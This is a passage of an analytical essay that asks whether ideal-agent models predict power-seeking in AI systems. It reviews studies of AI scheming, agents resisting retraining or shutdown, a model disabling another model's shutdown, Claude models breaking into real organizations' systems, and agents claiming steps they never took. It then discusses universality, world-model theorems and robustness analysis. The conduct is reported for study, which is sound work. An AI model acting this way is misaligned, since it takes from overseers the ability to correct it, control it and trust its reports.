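Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, varied the goal across 400 scenarios, each with an ordinary task that the model could complete honestly. They counted how often models schemed, meaning that they secretly pursued some other aim. With neither a long-term goal nor pressure, the rates ran from 22% to 32%. Pressure alone, such as a warning that the company would replace an unsuccessful agent, added between 2 and 8.5 percentage points. A long-term goal raised the rates far more:

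| Model | Scheming with a long-term goal |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% |
| o1 | 74% |

This is weaker support for the minimalist reading than it looks, because the long-term goals were themselves things like self-preservation and influence. In one example, Ruan and colleagues told the agent to make sure that its employer would keep it in service, so an agent that then tries to stay in service is following its instructions. Testing instrumental convergence would require assigning a goal such as balancing the accounts and seeing whether the model sought influence as a means to it.

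The absolute rates are also doubtful. Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed when given a goal and a hint. They used another language model to identify cases of scheming. In a comparison with human labels, it missed no scheming, but its accuracy and precision were both 83%. With no misses, the two figures can be equal only if it wrongly flagged every run without scheming in the comparison.

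Simple instructions can have a larger effect than assigned goals. *InstrumentalEval*, a set of test questions published in 2025, measures how often a model's answers express ideas such as evading shutdown or copying itself. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B expressed such ideas in 81.69% of answers when the prompt ended with a short text in favour of such behaviour, and in 2.82% when the text was against it. The added text clearly caused this difference, but because it recommended the behaviour, the result can't show whether a goal would have produced it unprompted.

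Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models, including some from late 2026, in situations where a simulated person presented the agent with a decision about itself, such as having to accept retraining or pass its work to a replacement. They wrote 46 basic scenarios and, for 12 of these, added eight variants, each lowering one pressure. The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of runs, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

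The severity of the consequences for the agent mattered most. When the scenario threatened restriction instead of deletion, agents blocked the outcome in 12% of runs, down from 24%. Lowering the severity was also the only change that reduced self-preservation in which agents cited their own fate, while four other changes reduced self-preservation in which they cited the task. Task pursuit may therefore be one of two causes, although an agent's stated reasons may not be what drives its behaviour. Goal pursuit could explain the drop, because deletion ends an agent's work more completely than restriction does, but so could role-play, because deletion makes a more dramatic story.

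A comparison between a model and its possible successor is more informative, because a model that judges only by results should give the same verdict on an upgrade in either role. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' verdicts instead depended on their role. As the system in use, they tended to favour themselves when the successor was only slightly better, but as the successor, most favoured themselves as soon as there was any difference. The bias faded as the successor's advantage grew. Pursuit of the stated goal can't explain why the verdict changed with the role, but a habit of arguing for whichever side the prompt assigns might.

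Models that protect one another provide further evidence against a single cause. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no sabotage for self-preservation once it removed language stressing the importance of the goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language, and Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a good history. Their possible explanations, reported in a second Fortune article (2026), include patterns learned from human writing, which would point to training data, and a general aversion to harming other agents, which would be a goal that no user had assigned.

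### Training that rewards results

If goal pursuit drives power-seeking, training that makes a model better at pursuing goals should make it seek power more. Yufei He and colleagues designed *InstrumentalEval* to test this. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), they compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human judgements of their answers. They expected more instrumental behaviour from the models trained directly by reinforcement learning. But the models also differ in size, data and safety training, so we can't tell from their scores alone which factor caused a difference.

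Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided much of this problem by following a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of the model saved before, during and after its reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

| Stage | Share of answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
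| After training on examples | 25% |
| After training on preferences | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| Final version | 12% |

The final version gave 9 such answers out of 76, compared with 19 before the preference training. The rate for a 32-billion-parameter version also fell, from 36% to 22%. In this model family, more training on results did not lead to more instrumental reasoning, and much of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began.

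The result is evidence against a simple link between reinforcement learning and power-seeking, but only weak evidence against goal pursuit as the cause. A model trained on maths problems gains nothing from staying in operation after it solves one, so this training gives it little practice in protecting the means to a long-term goal. The test also scored the model's written answers rather than its actions. The two language models that judged the answers agreed in 69% of cases on average but only 55% at the peak, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

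### Consistent and inconsistent errors

All these experiments ask what produces a kind of behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask instead whether a model's failures look like the pursuit of any goal at all. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a mean squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A second model answers 6 half the time and 12 the other half. Its average is 9, so its squared bias is 1, its variance is 9 and its mean squared error is 10. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 90% for the second model. A competent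 agent with the wrong goal should miss in the same direction every time, so its error-incoherence should be low.

The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models' errors became less consistent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, even among attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt.

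Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer, but their bias fell faster than their variance. They seem to have learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

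This is evidence against using a perfect optimizer to predict how models fail on long tasks. If each step goes right 99% of the time and one error ruins the plan, a 100-step plan succeeds only 37% of the time. But the finding doesn't show what drives power-seeking, because none of these tasks offered power as a means to an end, and in the simple shutdown example even an agent that chose its outcomes at random usually stayed on. Inconsistency can also be partly reduced. Averaging nine independent answers would cut the variance in the example from 9 to 1 without changing the bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with o4-mini, but they note that an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. They add that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

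### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which nobody had set out to test for power-seeking. Its Claude models were doing security exercises that required them to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they broke into real organizations' systems. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

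Anthropic found that the models pursued the exercise recklessly and explained away signs that their surroundings were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide their actions. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to obtain accounts, money and access to other systems because its plan required them. This is close to Bostrom's prediction that an agent would acquire resources as a means to an unrelated goal, and it supports the view that pursuing the assigned task was a cause of the behavior. The model also kept to one aim for many hours. The four incidents involved only seven runs, and when Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, it found no other cases as serious. The incidents show that such behavior is possible, but they don't establish how often it would occur under similar conditions.

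Anthropic then restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited what it saw. At one of these points, when the signs of a real target were made clearer, the share of runs in which the model remarked that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on acting outside the exercise about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet made it abandon its original route. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time after three more steps of its own work. An ideal agent would give the rule the same weight in both cases. Anthropic suspects momentum, a tendency to continue a course of action because it is already under way.

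Training also mattered. None of Anthropic's released models carried out a different attack in a simplified simulation. Researchers then tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged cheating for reward, and it carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Both versions of Opus had the same assignment but had been trained to pursue it differently, so having a goal was not sufficient to produce the attack.

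The models' behavior also didn't vary consistently with whether they treated a situation as real. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 behaved worse when it stated that the situation was real. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they treated the situation as fake in some way. One possible reason is that "this is a test" can mean either that someone is watching or that nobody will get hurt. Researchers drawing conclusions about real situations therefore can't correct for a model's suspicions by assuming that suspicion always makes it behave better.

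### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most of these studies add or remove a goal, or vary the severity of a threat. A sharper test would keep the goal, the threat and the instructions about shutdown fixed, and change only how the shutdown affects the goal. Suppose an agent's job is to keep a hospital's stock records accurate, and its operators announce that they will delete it that evening.

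| What happens to the records after the deletion | If the agent pursues its task | If it plays a threatened machine | If it follows the wording about shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody maintains them | Resists, unless told to put shutdown first | Resists | Same response in all three cases |
| An equally good system takes over | Has no reason to resist | Resists | Same response |
| A better system needs the agent's computer | Helps with its own deletion | Resists | Same response |

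The agent would need to see proof that the successor works, since some models in the blackmail study doubted the description they read. The announcement should look like a routine notice. The experimenters should judge the agent by the actions it took with its tools, because Zhang and colleagues found that in 43% of their self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in conversation but never took the step it had promised to take or claimed to have taken. To reliably detect a fall in resistance from 20% to 10%, the experimenters would need about 200 runs in each condition, spread over many jobs so that the result didn't depend on a hospital setting.

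To study goals learned in training, rather than goals given in a prompt, researchers could train copies of one model on long tasks, each with a different objective that no later prompt mentions. Other copies would get the same amount of training on short problems with no lasting consequences. Half of each group would start from a version trained without stories about AI systems resisting their makers. Goal pursuit would be the difference-maker if copies with many different objectives all came to protect their means of acting, the copies trained on short problems did not, and leaving out the stories made little difference. If leaving out the stories removed most of the behaviour, the models would have learned it from human writing.

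## Universality: whether all capable optimizers behave alike

We can learn little about AI systems with a different design from experiments on today's language models alone. To apply a result from one design to another, or from AIXI to a neural network, we need a reason to think the differences between them don't matter. Physicists and statisticians have such reasons for some kinds of system, which they group into universality classes. If all capable optimizers formed such a class, an ideal-agent model could be wrong about nearly everything inside a trained network and still correctly predict some of what the network does.

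### How details wash out

A die has six equally likely results and a coin has two, but averages of many rolls and of many flips follow the same curve, the bell curve. This is the central limit theorem. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the average of 10,000 flips has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard deviation, or typical distance from that value, of 0.005. For 10,000 rolls, the figures are 3.5 and about 0.017. Each average lands within one standard deviation of its expected value about 68% of the time and within two about 95% of the time.

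One can watch the differences disappear. Add the throws in pairs, rescale the sums so that their spread stays the same, and repeat. A number called excess kurtosis compares the weight of a distribution's extremes with that of a bell curve, for which it is zero. Each round of pairing halves it:

| Throws added together | Coin | Die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | −1.27 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.63 |
| 16 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
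| 1,024 | −0.002 | −0.001 |

A bell curve goes through this procedure unchanged, so mathematicians call it a fixed point.

The theorem has exceptions. Suppose someone stands a metre from an endless straight wall, repeatedly points a torch at it in random directions and marks where the beam lands. Most marks are nearby, but a few are so far away that the variance is infinite, and the average of a thousand marks is exactly as scattered as a single mark. The theorem also requires the throws to be independent, or nearly so. If 10,000 dice always show the same number, their average varies as much as a single die.

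Phase transitions provide the best-known physical example. When a sealed container of liquid and vapour gets hotter, their densities $\rho$ approach each other, and at a critical temperature $T_c$ they become equal. A magnet loses its magnetization $M$ at a critical temperature of its own. Just below that point, fluids and magnets whose atoms can point only up or down follow the same law:

$$\rho_{\text{liquid}} - \rho_{\text{vapour}} \propto (T_c - T)^{\beta}, \qquad M \propto (T_c - T)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.33$$

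Getting eight times closer to the critical temperature therefore halves both quantities. The critical temperature is not universal: it is 31°C for carbon dioxide and 374°C for water. The exponent changes if the atoms can point in any direction, and it is 1/8 in a flat magnet one atom thick. Systems in the same class therefore share some properties but not others, and a few details determine which class a system belongs to.

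Physicists explain the shared exponent by renormalization, which resembles the pairing of throws. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (Povich 2016) describes a simple version for magnets. Physicists divide the atoms into blocks of four, replace each block with a single atom that points the way most of the four do, shrink the picture back to the original spacing and repeat. Systems that reach the same fixed point form a universality class.

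### What does the explaining

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) base an account of scientific models on such cases. Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a computer model of a fluid. Its particles sit on a hexagonal grid, move one step at a time in one of six directions, and turn by 60 degrees when they collide with zero total momentum. No real fluid works like this, yet the particles' average motion closely matches real flow, including flow through a pipe. The automaton and real fluids share three features: particles affect only their neighbours, particle number and momentum stay constant, and no direction is special. Batterman and Rice argue that the model is explanatory because renormalization shows why all the other details are irrelevant, not because it shares these features with real fluids.

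Their second example is closer to AI, because selection produces the pattern. Many species have about as many males as females. Ronald Fisher's explanation is that when one sex is rarer, parents who tend to produce that sex have more grandchildren, so the tendency spreads until the numbers are equal. The species' anatomy and way of life make no difference, provided that sons and daughters take the same parental resources to raise. If a son took twice as much, there would be two daughters for every son.

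Marc Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, objects that the explanation still relies on common features, since arriving at the same fixed point is itself a feature that the model and the real fluid share. Lange adds that if the automaton explains water because both belong to the same class, then water should also explain the automaton, and no scientist reasons that way. He also argues that an explanation that cites a symmetry is not incomplete just because it leaves open why the symmetry holds.

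*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many fluids, so neither the automaton nor water has to explain the other. Without renormalization, we also couldn't tell whether the automaton resembled water by coincidence, or how far to trust the resemblance. Povich agrees with Lange about common features and argues that renormalization shows that details are irrelevant but not why. For instance, scientists know that the cerebellum appears to be irrelevant to consciousness, but not why. Povich regards renormalization as a method for discovering which features matter.

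On either view, someone has to examine a particular system to establish that it belongs to the class. Liquid crystals flow, but their molecules are often rod-shaped and favour one direction, so the usual equations for fluids fail unless modified. Povich also mentions bees, whose sons and daughters take different amounts of resources to raise.

### The corresponding argument about AI

An argument of this kind for ideal-agent models would need three premises:

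1. Capable optimizers form a class. Beyond some level of capability, differences in architecture, training and hardware stop affecting certain behaviours.
2. Those behaviours include the ones people want to predict, such as seeking power.
3. Ideal agents and trained networks both belong to the class.

If all capable optimizers behave alike, we could study the ideal agent and expect the network to behave the same way. This argument would also avoid Rice's objection that few models divide neatly into accurate and distorted parts, because the ideal agent wouldn't need any accurate parts.

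The first premise needs a measure of capability that doesn't include the behaviour in question; otherwise it is true by definition. The second could be false even if the first is true, since power-seeking might vary among capable optimizers as the critical temperature varies among fluids. The third could be false if networks have some feature that puts them in another class, as liquid crystals do.

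All three would be easier to assess with a counterpart to renormalization, a procedure that makes agents more alike at each step and at a known rate. The obvious candidate is to give agents longer tasks and require a higher success rate. Fewer ways of succeeding then remain, and whatever the remaining agents have in common can't depend on how they work inside. Researchers have made this idea precise for one property, knowledge of the environment.

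### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent capable of reaching many different goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume a finite, fully observed environment whose rules never change and in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as an input and does not choose its actions at random. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They assume nothing about the agent's architecture or training, and do not require the agent to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

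The proof extracts the agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a door succeed 70% of the time. An experimenter gives it the goal of making 100 attempts and betting correctly, with its first action, on whether at most $k$ or more than $k$ of them will succeed. A competent robot will bet on "more than $k$" when $k$ is 50 and on "at most $k$" when $k$ is 90, and it will switch near 70. An observer who knows nothing about the door can estimate the probability from the switching point. With $\delta = 0.1$, the robot may choose the worse bet only if that bet's chance of success is at least 90% of the other's, so the switching point can't move far.

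If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate extracted from the agent, then

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.5 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points at depth 101 and 0.75 points at depth 10,001. Estimates from two agents of entirely different design could then differ by at most 15 points at depth 101 and 1.5 points at depth 10,001, which is the kind of shrinkage that renormalization provides.

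Richens and colleagues show that an agent that cares only about the next step is an exception, because it can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. They also note that, for other agents, the theorem shows that the policy contains this information but not that the agent uses it to plan.

They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tried, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the bound would suggest.

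That assumption is a problem for the idea of a universality class. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the present state. They prove that unless such an agent is optimal, it will miss any fixed standard of success on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, if an agent does 2% worse than the best possible at one step, then on a goal that repeats the step 35 times, its chance of success is less than half the best possible. So only an optimal agent of this kind can keep the same $\delta$ as the depth grows without limit. The theorem still applies to imperfect agents at limited depths, but only ideal agents can reach the limit in which they would all agree.

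Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. If it does well on goals that depend on a single transition, the error for that transition is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P)$$

With a depth of 49, a $\delta$ of 0.05 and a probability of 0.5, this is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 10.5 from the earlier formula. The basic procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge where we already know that probability. Two shopping agents that both log in reliably must know how the login page responds, but they may have quite different and equally wrong information about the returns policy. This description seems to fit current systems. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) reports that language-model agents' knowledge of their surroundings is usually spread across prompts, network weights,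 tools and controlling software, in fragments that are hard to inspect.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes other assumptions. It extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that don't see everything. The second extension requires goals that refer to the real state of the world, because an optimal agent needn't know the underlying world if its goals refer only to what it observes. Cifuentes also points out that when the world is partly hidden, an agent can succeed by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random until it has made enough attempts, because nothing penalizes delay. With a time penalty, the result might be false.

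*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of tests. Even perfect performance on simple bets doesn't reveal the underlying probability, because someone who bets on rain whenever it is more likely than not makes the same bet at 60% as at 90%. To estimate the probability, the observer has to offer the agent a choice between betting on rain and a lottery with known odds, and vary the odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and flawless choices, the estimate is typically off by at most 5 percentage points.

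Together these results support a limited form of the first premise. Agents that succeed at the same demanding tasks must have some of the same information, whatever they are made of. But the tasks in the proofs are close to direct questions about probabilities, so it is not very surprising that an agent must know the answers to do well on them.

### Whether learners arrive at the same concepts

In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture that agents with the same information will mostly organize it in similar ways. Most of the detail in one part of the world has no noticeable effect on distant parts. For example, a thermometer across the room responds to the temperature of the air, not to the path of each molecule. Wentworth expects a wide range of learners, human and artificial, to form concepts that match the summary information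 that does affect distant parts.

Later work by Wentworth and David Lorell gives conditions under which two learners' summaries must agree. Suppose both learners make the same predictions about two variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The first learner's summary, $\Lambda$, accounts for all the dependence between them, so they are independent given $\Lambda$. The second learner's summary, $\Lambda'$, can be computed from either variable alone. Once we know $\Lambda$, we learn nothing more about $X_2$ from $X_1$. But we can compute $\Lambda'$ from $X_1$, and $\Lambda'$ is also a function of $X_2$, so $\Lambda$ must already determine $\Lambda'$. If each summary meets both conditions, each determines the other.

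Suppose one person sees the first 1,000 flips of a bent coin and another sees the next 1,000. Any resemblance between the two sets comes from the coin's bias, which each person can estimate to within about 1.6 percentage points, so their estimates will be nearly the same. After only ten flips each, their estimates would typically be off by about 16 points and might be far apart.

As in the central limit theorem, the details of the individual flips stop mattering. But the mathematics applies only where such a summary exists, and it doesn't show that training makes a network use it. Nayebi's result about memory has a similar gap. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither agent's memory records distinctions the tests don't require, then their memories must contain the same distinctions, apart from labelling. The second condition may not hold for a large network, which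 has plenty of room for unnecessary distinctions.

Researchers can also compare real networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. In one test, they compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text. For each picture and its caption, they listed the items each network treated as most similar and measured the share that appeared on both lists. More capable language models agreed better with the image models, but the share reached only about 0.16. If each list has ten items, that is fewer than two in common, though chance would produce a share of only about 0.01 with a thousand items to choose from.

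Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured, because making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise their similarity scores. They correct for this by shuffling the data to estimate the score that chance would produce for networks of that size. After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappears. The networks' representations still match significantly in which items are neighbours, even between images and text, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

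*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks measures of agreement from weak to strong and reaches a similar conclusion. The Platonic hypothesis concerns the strongest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it comes from overlap between neighbours, which is among the weakest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that even networks with similar internal structure may not represent the same reality.

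The remaining agreement among networks is also weak evidence of universality, because today's networks are not independent samples of possible minds. Their developers use similar designs and overlapping data, so the networks might agree because of this common origin. A better test would compare networks that have little in common except their capability.

### Shared knowledge and shared goals

Even complete agreement about the world would not support the second premise. Richens and colleagues describe how an environment, a goal and a policy are related. One can work out a good policy from the environment and the goal by planning. One can try to infer the goal from the policy and the environment, and their own theorem shows how to infer the environment from the policy and the goal. Each inference needs two of the three, so a shared model of the world doesn't determine what an agent will do.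 A chess program that tries to win and one that tries to lose as quickly as possible need the same knowledge of the rules. The retargetability theorems do link many goals to one behaviour, but they do this by counting possible goals and don't show that trained systems come to share any.

Current models do not behave alike when their own survival is at stake. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, even two Gemini models differed widely in how often they acted to protect themselves. Someone who believes in a universality class could answer that these models are still too far from the limit, just as fluids far below their critical temperature don't follow the shared law. If so, the differences between models should shrink as capability grows, which researchers could check by giving the same scenarios to successive generations of models from several developers.

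Independence from architecture has been shown only for a narrower behaviour, choosing correctly where a wrong choice lowers the score. Nayebi proves, for instance, that a successful agent must remember whatever it needs to tell apart situations that look the same but call for opposite bets. Suppose a hospital robot has to say whether a patient is behind a closed door, and the chance is 90% in the morning and 10% at night. A robot that remembers the time of day will be right 90% of the time, while one that doesn't will be right half the time on average. Any robot that does well on this test must therefore keep track of the time, whatever its design.

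Fisher's argument works in the same way, because parents who produce too many children of the more common sex have fewer grandchildren. Resistance to shutdown is different if no training task includes a shutdown. A network that would resist and one that would comply can then get the same score, so training for capability is no reason to expect one rather than the other. If resisting earns a higher score in some tasks, capable systems may well converge on it there, but that would depend on the tasks, and one would have to examine them to find out.

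## Multiple-models idealization: results that hold across incompatible models of AI agents

If capable systems don't all behave alike, no single model can represent them all. Researchers describe AI agents with several models that contradict one another, even about whether the agent has goals. They can still use them all, either by looking for conclusions that follow from every model or by choosing different models for different questions. Ecologists have long used the first approach because they have no complete theory with which to judge how much error each simplification introduces.

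### Truth from several false models

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, worried that a prediction might come from a model's simplifications instead of its biology. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If the models led to similar results, Levins concluded that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and called the common result a robust theorem.

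Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turns this remark into a procedure with four steps and illustrates it with predators and prey. In the simplest model, the numbers of prey $V$ and predators $P$ change as follows:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP$$

Here $r$ is the prey's growth rate, $m$ is the predators' death rate, $a$ is the rate at which predators catch prey, and $b$ is the number of new predators per prey caught. The two populations rise and fall forever around averages of $r/a$ predators and $m/(ab)$ prey. If $r$ is 1, $m$ is 0.5, $a$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 0.1, the averages are 100 predators and 500 prey. If the prey is a pest and a farmer sprays a poison that harms both species, so that $r$ falls to 0.8 and $m$ rises to 0.7, the averages become 80 predators and 700 prey. Ecologists call this effect the Volterra principle.

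The first step is to check whether different models give the same result. If the habitat can support only 2,000 prey, the endless cycles disappear, but the poison still raises the prey from 500 to 700, while the predators fall from 75 to 52. The principle also holds in a third model, in which each predator can eat only a limited amount.

Next, the modeller looks for the structure that produces the result in each model. Here, the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the deaths of predators mostly control the number of prey. This gives the conditional statement that, other things being equal, a general poison will favour the prey in any system with that structure. The modeller then says what the mathematics stands for in the world, such as sharks and cod, and finally varies the situation to find out when the structure stops producing the result.

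Agreement between models can also mislead, because the models may share an unintended assumption. In one model of a single species and another of many species, faster-breeding populations are smaller on average. Levins traced both results to an unintended feature of the equations, in which a high growth rate also makes a population crash faster when it exceeds what its environment can support. Adding outside predators can reverse the result. If the environment supports 1,000 animals and predators remove them at a rate of 0.1, a population with a growth rate of 0.2 settles at 500, while one with a growth rate of 0.5 settles at 800.

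### Can agreement among false models prove anything?

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that agreement among models can't show that a result is true. If we knew that one of the models was true, anything that followed from all of them would be true. But modellers usually know that all their models are false, and false models can agree on a falsehood. For example, all models in which natural selection is the only force acting on a population imply that the population is infinite. No real population is infinite, so this agreement only reflects how the models are built.

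Weisberg accepts the logic but replies that robustness analysis isn't meant to confirm anything by itself. It identifies a conditional statement that we have reason to believe on other grounds. Ecologists have used such equations successfully before, so they have reason to think that what follows from the equations will also hold in a population they describe. Weisberg calls this low-level confirmation. To predict what will happen in a particular sea, ecologists must still show that the structure is present there and that nothing overrides it.

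*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni 2010) replies that Orzack and Sober treat each model as true or false as a whole, when a false model can contain true assumptions. The paper separates substantial assumptions, which describe the causes a modeller cares about, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. For instance, Paul Krugman's model of why industry gathers in one region treats transport costs as if part of every shipment melted on the way, like an iceberg. Later economists replaced this formula and the one for consumers' tastes, and the models still predicted clustering under the same conditions, so the result doesn't depend on the melting. Anyone who already found the substantial assumptions plausible now has more reason to believe that the causes they describe could produce the clustering.

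This reply requires the false assumptions to be suitably independent. Kuorikoski and colleagues proposed an independence condition, but the philosopher Margherita Harris argued in 2021 that it isn't credible. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts her criticism but argues that showing one false assumption to be dispensable is enough for a small gain in confidence, while high confidence requires showing this for every false assumption.

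Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, adds that such gains become empirical only indirectly, when the shared core of the models also accounts for something scientists have observed. Suppose the shared core of a set of climate models produces both the past warming we have measured and the future warming the models predict. If the models' other false assumptions turn out not to affect either result, the measurements lend some support to the prediction.

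### Five models of an AI agent

In the utility-maximizer model, an AI system that arranges freight for a shipping company has a single ranking of all possible futures and always takes the action with the best expected result.

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer Janus, described language models differently. On this view, the network predicts text, and can simulate characters by doing so. One prompt leads it to simulate the diligent freight agent, and another could lead the same network to simulate a swindler. The network doesn't need goals of its own to simulate a character that has them.

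Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who set out shard theory in the same year, expect training to build many separate drives, or "shards". Each becomes active in situations like those in which it earned reward. In the freight system, a complaint might activate a drive to placate customers, and a price list might activate a drive to cut costs. The system's behaviour depends on which drives are active and how strong they are, so it may not rank whole futures consistently.

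In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI need not be an agent. The freight system could be a bundle of services. One finds routes, another drafts contracts and a third checks the drafts, each with a bounded task and a limited budget. The bundle may outperform any human shipping department without any part having a goal for the company.

The fifth model, the active predictor, comes from theoretical neuroscience. Levine sets it beside the utility maximizer as one of two views of agency. Its goal is a probability distribution $g$ over observations, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to receive. It then acts to make them come true. A creature whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. It chooses the policy $\pi$ with the lowest score on

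$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[-\log g(x_t)\big] - \sum_t I_\pi(z_t; x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $z_t$ is the hidden state of the world. The first sum is the surprise the agent expects, measured against its goal. The second is the amount it expects its observations to tell it about the hidden state.

One can translate between these two views by setting

$$u(\tau) = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$$

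With this utility function, minimizing the first sum is the same as maximizing expected utility. The translation covers only goals that concern observations and add up over time. It leaves out a maximizer that cares whether the cargo has arrived rather than whether the screen shows that it has.

Even where the translation works, the information term can make the two agents choose differently. Suppose an agent has one step left and wants to see a green light, so $g$ is 0.9 for green and 0.1 for red. It can watch either a lamp that is green 80% of the time at random, or a gauge that is green exactly when a pump is working. It thinks the pump is 70% likely to be working.

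| | Expected surprise (bits) | Information about the pump (bits) | Active predictor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Gauge | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

The utility maximizer watches the lamp because it has no later decision that knowing about the pump could help with. The active predictor watches the gauge. If there were more steps, the maximizer might choose the gauge too, but only if the information would help it get more green lights later. Levine describes the active predictor's direct interest in information as a less demanding substitute for that kind of planning.

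These models can't all be true as complete descriptions of one system. If the prompt changes from "freight agent" to "pirate", a maximizer keeps the same utility function, but a simulator may play someone who wants to steal the cargo. An active predictor tries to make the world match its distribution, while a simulator's predictions need not serve any purpose. A maximizer's preferences are consistent across situations, whereas shards may conflict, and Drexler's bundle has no single agent to hold the preferences.

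### Which models predict resistance to shutdown?

Suppose the operators announce that they will switch the freight system off tonight, and the system has access to a setting that would stop them. None of the five models predicts resistance without a further assumption.

| Model | Does it predict resistance? | What one has to add | What has the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximizer | For some utility functions | Its utility depends on events after tonight, and staying on is worth the cost of resisting | The whole agent |
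| Simulator | In some roles | The prompt and training texts make a resisting character likely, and it stays in role long enough to act | The character |
| Active predictor | For some goal distributions | It counts the steps after shutdown and gives a low probability to seeing nothing | The goal distribution |
| Shards | In some situations | The announcement sets off a drive, such as finishing the job, that outweighs any drive to cooperate | A drive, or several |
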